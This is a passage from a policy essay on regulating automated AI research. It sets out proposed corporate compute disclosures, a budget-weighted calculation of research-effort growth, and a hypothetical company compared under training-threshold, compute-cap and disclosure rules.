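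Governments could build some of these systems before they agree on a limit. RAND, an American research institute, recommends that the United States develop ways to track computing power, as well as technology to verify future agreements (Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, and any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

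### What companies could publish

A disclosure rule leaves companies free to use their chips as they like but requires them to report what they do. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up the most detailed list of what such reports could contain. They chose figures that they think companies can measure and could feasibly make public:

| What companies would publish | What it would help to estimate |
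|---|---|
| Training compute of models made since 2024, including compute used after pretraining | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Algorithmic efficiency measured at several model sizes | How much of the improvement depends on larger training runs |
| Staff numbers, with researchers separate from engineers and divided by seniority | Growth in human research labour |
| Spending on experiment compute, by field and over time | Whether experiments limit automated research |
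| Spending on inference compute, by field and over time | How much research labour AI supplies |
| Total research and development spending, with an index of the company's own input prices | Growth in total research effort |
| Trials that give researchers models of different ability | How much a better model adds to research |
| Results of AI agents, people and mixed teams on real model-training problems | What each kind of labour achieves for its cost |
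| Interviews with staff about where AI still does badly | Which parts of research people still have to do |
| Spending on data | Whether data could become scarce |
| Revenue over time, and how the cost of raising money changes as models improve | How strongly better models pay for more chips |

They also want the randomised trials of labour and experiment compute that Whitfill and Wu proposed. They most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how companies divide their research budgets, and how much AI contributes directly, for example its share of technical advances.

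The division of the budget matters because growth in research effort is calculated as an average of the growth in staff, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff grow 2.5-fold in a year, experiment compute 3.3-fold and inference compute for research tenfold. If inference takes 10 percent of the budget and staff take 30 percent, research effort grows about 3.4-fold. If inference takes 40 percent and staff 20 percent, it grows about 4.9-fold. With algorithms improving threefold in both cases, the uplift per index point needed for self-sustaining acceleration is about 17 percent in the first case and 22 percent in the second. There is currently no public figure for inference's share of the budget, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

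Publishing detailed spending by field could show competitors which ideas a company considers promising, and Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence for a similar reason. A rule could require companies to give the detailed figures to a regulator and publish only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's reading of the details.

### One company under three rules

Suppose a company owns the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and buys no more. In the first year, 200,000 chips serve customers, 150,000 run experiments and 50,000 run AI researchers. The other 100,000 train a new model for 90 days, which takes about 3 × 10^26 operations. In the second year, the company trains no large model and uses those 100,000 chips to run more AI researchers. The other chips do the same work as before. Each chip runs one AI researcher at first, and ten after efficiency improves.

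| Rule | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (10^25 or 10^26 operations) | The new model is above both thresholds, so the company takes on the duties for it | No new model crosses a threshold |
| Research compute cap of 200,000 H100s | The company is exactly at the cap | The company is 100,000 chips over the cap and has to cut back |
| Disclosure of how the company uses its compute | AI researchers take a quarter of research compute | AI researchers take half of research compute |

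The company goes from 50,000 AI researchers to 1.5 million between the two years, but a training threshold would not detect the increase. California's law would still require the company to assess the risks of using its existing model internally, so the state might learn that something had changed, but it would not receive the number of copies. A chip registry would show the same 500,000 chips in both years.

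Under the research compute cap, the company has to give up the extra chips, but it can still run AI researchers on 50,000 chips. After the tenfold gain in efficiency, those chips run 500,000 copies instead of 50,000. To hold the number of copies constant, the regulator would have to cut that part of the cap to 5,000 chips.

The disclosure rule reveals the shift to AI researchers but does not stop it. With annual reports, the public could learn of the shift a year after it began. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about as much in one year as they used to in two. Monthly reports to a regulator would leave more time to respond, if the company labelled its AI researchers honestly and the regulator had the power to act.
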